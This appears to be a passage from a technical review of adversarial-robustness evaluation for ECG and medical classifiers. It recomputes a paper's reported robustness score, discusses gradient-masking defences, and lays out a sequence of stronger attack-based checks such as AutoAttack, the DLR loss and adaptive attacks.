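The MIT-BIH results look more believable. At ε = 0.1, CASLCNet's accuracy was 92.44% without an attack, 89.56% under FGSM, 88.43% under MI-FGSM and 85.26% under PGD, which is a plausible order. Under PGD, accuracy fell to 53.28% at ε = 0.2 and 23.24% at ε = 0.3, close to the 20% that guessing would give with five classes of equal size.

The paper's headline figure for this dataset is a combined score of 91.03% under PGD, which is hard to square with an accuracy of 23.24% at the largest budget. According to the paper, the score covers budgets up to 0.3. The published accuracies allow a reader to recalculate it, joining the points with straight lines to get the average:

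| Calculation for MIT-BIH under PGD | Budgets up to 0.1 | Budgets up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 89.6% | 65.7% |
| Clean accuracy × average accuracy | 82.9% | 60.8% |
| Square root of that product | 91.03% | 77.9% |

The formula does not give the published score for either range if it is read as a plain product. Taking the square root of the product gives the published score, but only if the average stops at 0.1. The same calculation also reproduces the paper's score under SAP on MIT-BIH and both of its scores on CPSC2018, where the stated limit is 0.1. The 91.03% therefore very likely leaves out the two budgets at which the network fails. Averaging over the stated range would give 77.9%.

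The comparison between methods may still be fair if Chen and colleagues calculated every score the same way. But they also used the 0.1 budget in training on MIT-BIH, so the headline figure covers only perturbations of the size the network was trained to resist.

### Classifiers without gradients

A more radical approach is to build a classifier with no useful gradient. Shao and colleagues describe one such ECG network, by Yang and colleagues (2020), in which each unit outputs only the sign of its input. This output is constant except for a jump at zero, so backpropagation gives a gradient of zero. Shao and colleagues call the network "immune to traditional white-box attacks".

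That immunity depends on the method of attack. HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted labels, fooled the same network. An attacker with the weights could also use BPDA, which runs the network with its real sign units but replaces each with a smooth S-shaped curve when computing the gradient. The k-winners-take-all defence also deliberately made its gradients useless, and it lost almost all its robustness when Tramèr and colleagues adapted their attack to it.

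The network may still have some real robustness. Shao and colleagues report that HopSkipJump's changes were visible, which could mean that the nearest adversarial examples are further away than on an ordinary network. It could equally mean that the attack stopped too early, since label-only attacks need many queries to shrink a perturbation. Comparing the size of the changes on this network and an ordinary one, with the same large number of queries, would help to show which explanation is right. Shao and colleagues also report that the network is less accurate than ordinary ones on some data.

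Decision trees raise the same issue for patient records. CAPGD, a gradient attack, cannot run on a random forest, but the genetic search in CAA can, and it severely reduced the forest's accuracy. A missing result for a gradient attack therefore does not indicate whether a model is robust.

### A sequence of tests

The checks these papers advise can be run in sequence, starting with those that take the least work. A failure at any stage means that the earlier figures were too high.

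**1. Loss and gradient checks.** The evaluator plots the loss at each PGD step for a few dozen recordings. The loss should mostly rise. Counting the gradient entries that are exactly zero also helps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined an image classifier whose gradient entries were nearly all zero. Dividing its logits by a constant changed no predictions but made PGD far more effective.

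**2. Adding steps and restarts** exposes attacks that were too short or started at a bad point, including those with step-size faults in several ECG studies. It may change little if the network's gradients are masked, because more steps in a useless direction don't help.

**3. PGD can be run with the C&W loss.** This loss uses the margin between logits, which does not flatten when the model is very confident. Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 image models with the same kind of PGD. Average robust accuracy was 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the C&W loss. Improving the step sizes while keeping cross-entropy lowered it only to 54.0%, so the loss mattered more than the steps. Extreme scaling of the logits can still cause problems for the C&W loss, because the loss scales with them.

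**4. Run AutoAttack.** Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a package with no settings to tune. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step sizes on the schedule that CAPGD also uses. The others are FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and Square Attack, a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients. One version of Auto-PGD maximises the cross-entropy. The other uses a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which in its basic form is

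DLR = −(Z_y − max_{j≠y} Z_j) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If a network gives a normal CinC 2017 trace logits of 6 for normal, 4 for other rhythm, 1 for atrial fibrillation and −2 for noise, the DLR is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves it at −0.4.

Tests with AutoAttack covered more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported. For 13 models, the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

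The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is undefined for a mortality model with two classes because it needs a third logit. The targeted version in the standard package needs at least four classes and targets nine wrong ones in turn, but CinC 2017 has only three wrong classes. The package also assumes values between 0 and 1, so it can't be used on standardised vital signs unless the evaluator changes the limits.

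Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and RobustBench, a public ranking of image defences, uses it as one. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the ranking lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known accuracy under any attack.

**5. Transfer and query-based attacks.** The best substitute for a transfer attack is a network as close as possible to the defended one but without the suspected component. For CASLCNet, that would be the same network without channel weighting. Only a successful transfer attack is informative. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, and Shao and colleagues' defences all looked good under transfer attacks, whether or not they survived a direct attack. Query-based attacks don't need a substitute but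 can need more than 100,000 queries per input, so an evaluator may have to run them on only a sample of recordings.

**6. Designing an adaptive attack.** The evaluator reads the code, decides which part of the defence is stopping the attack, and works around it. For CASLCNet, the evaluator could compute the gradient as if the network averaged the channel weights over all nine diagnoses, in proportion to the auxiliary classifier's probabilities. The same backward pass could use a smoother norm in place of the ℓ∞ distance. The evaluator could also attack the auxiliary classifier first, so that the network weights its channels for the wrong diagnosis. In every case, the altered trace has to fool the original network.

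Recent tests of defences vary in rigour. The 2026 test of a speech purifier described earlier combined BPDA with EOT, and *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) ran PGD against a classifier and its detector together. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small comparison of attacks on image and text classifiers, cites the work on adaptive attacks but uses FGSM and PGD. It treats simple preprocessing defences as partial mitigations, and results from those two attacks could not support a much stronger claim.
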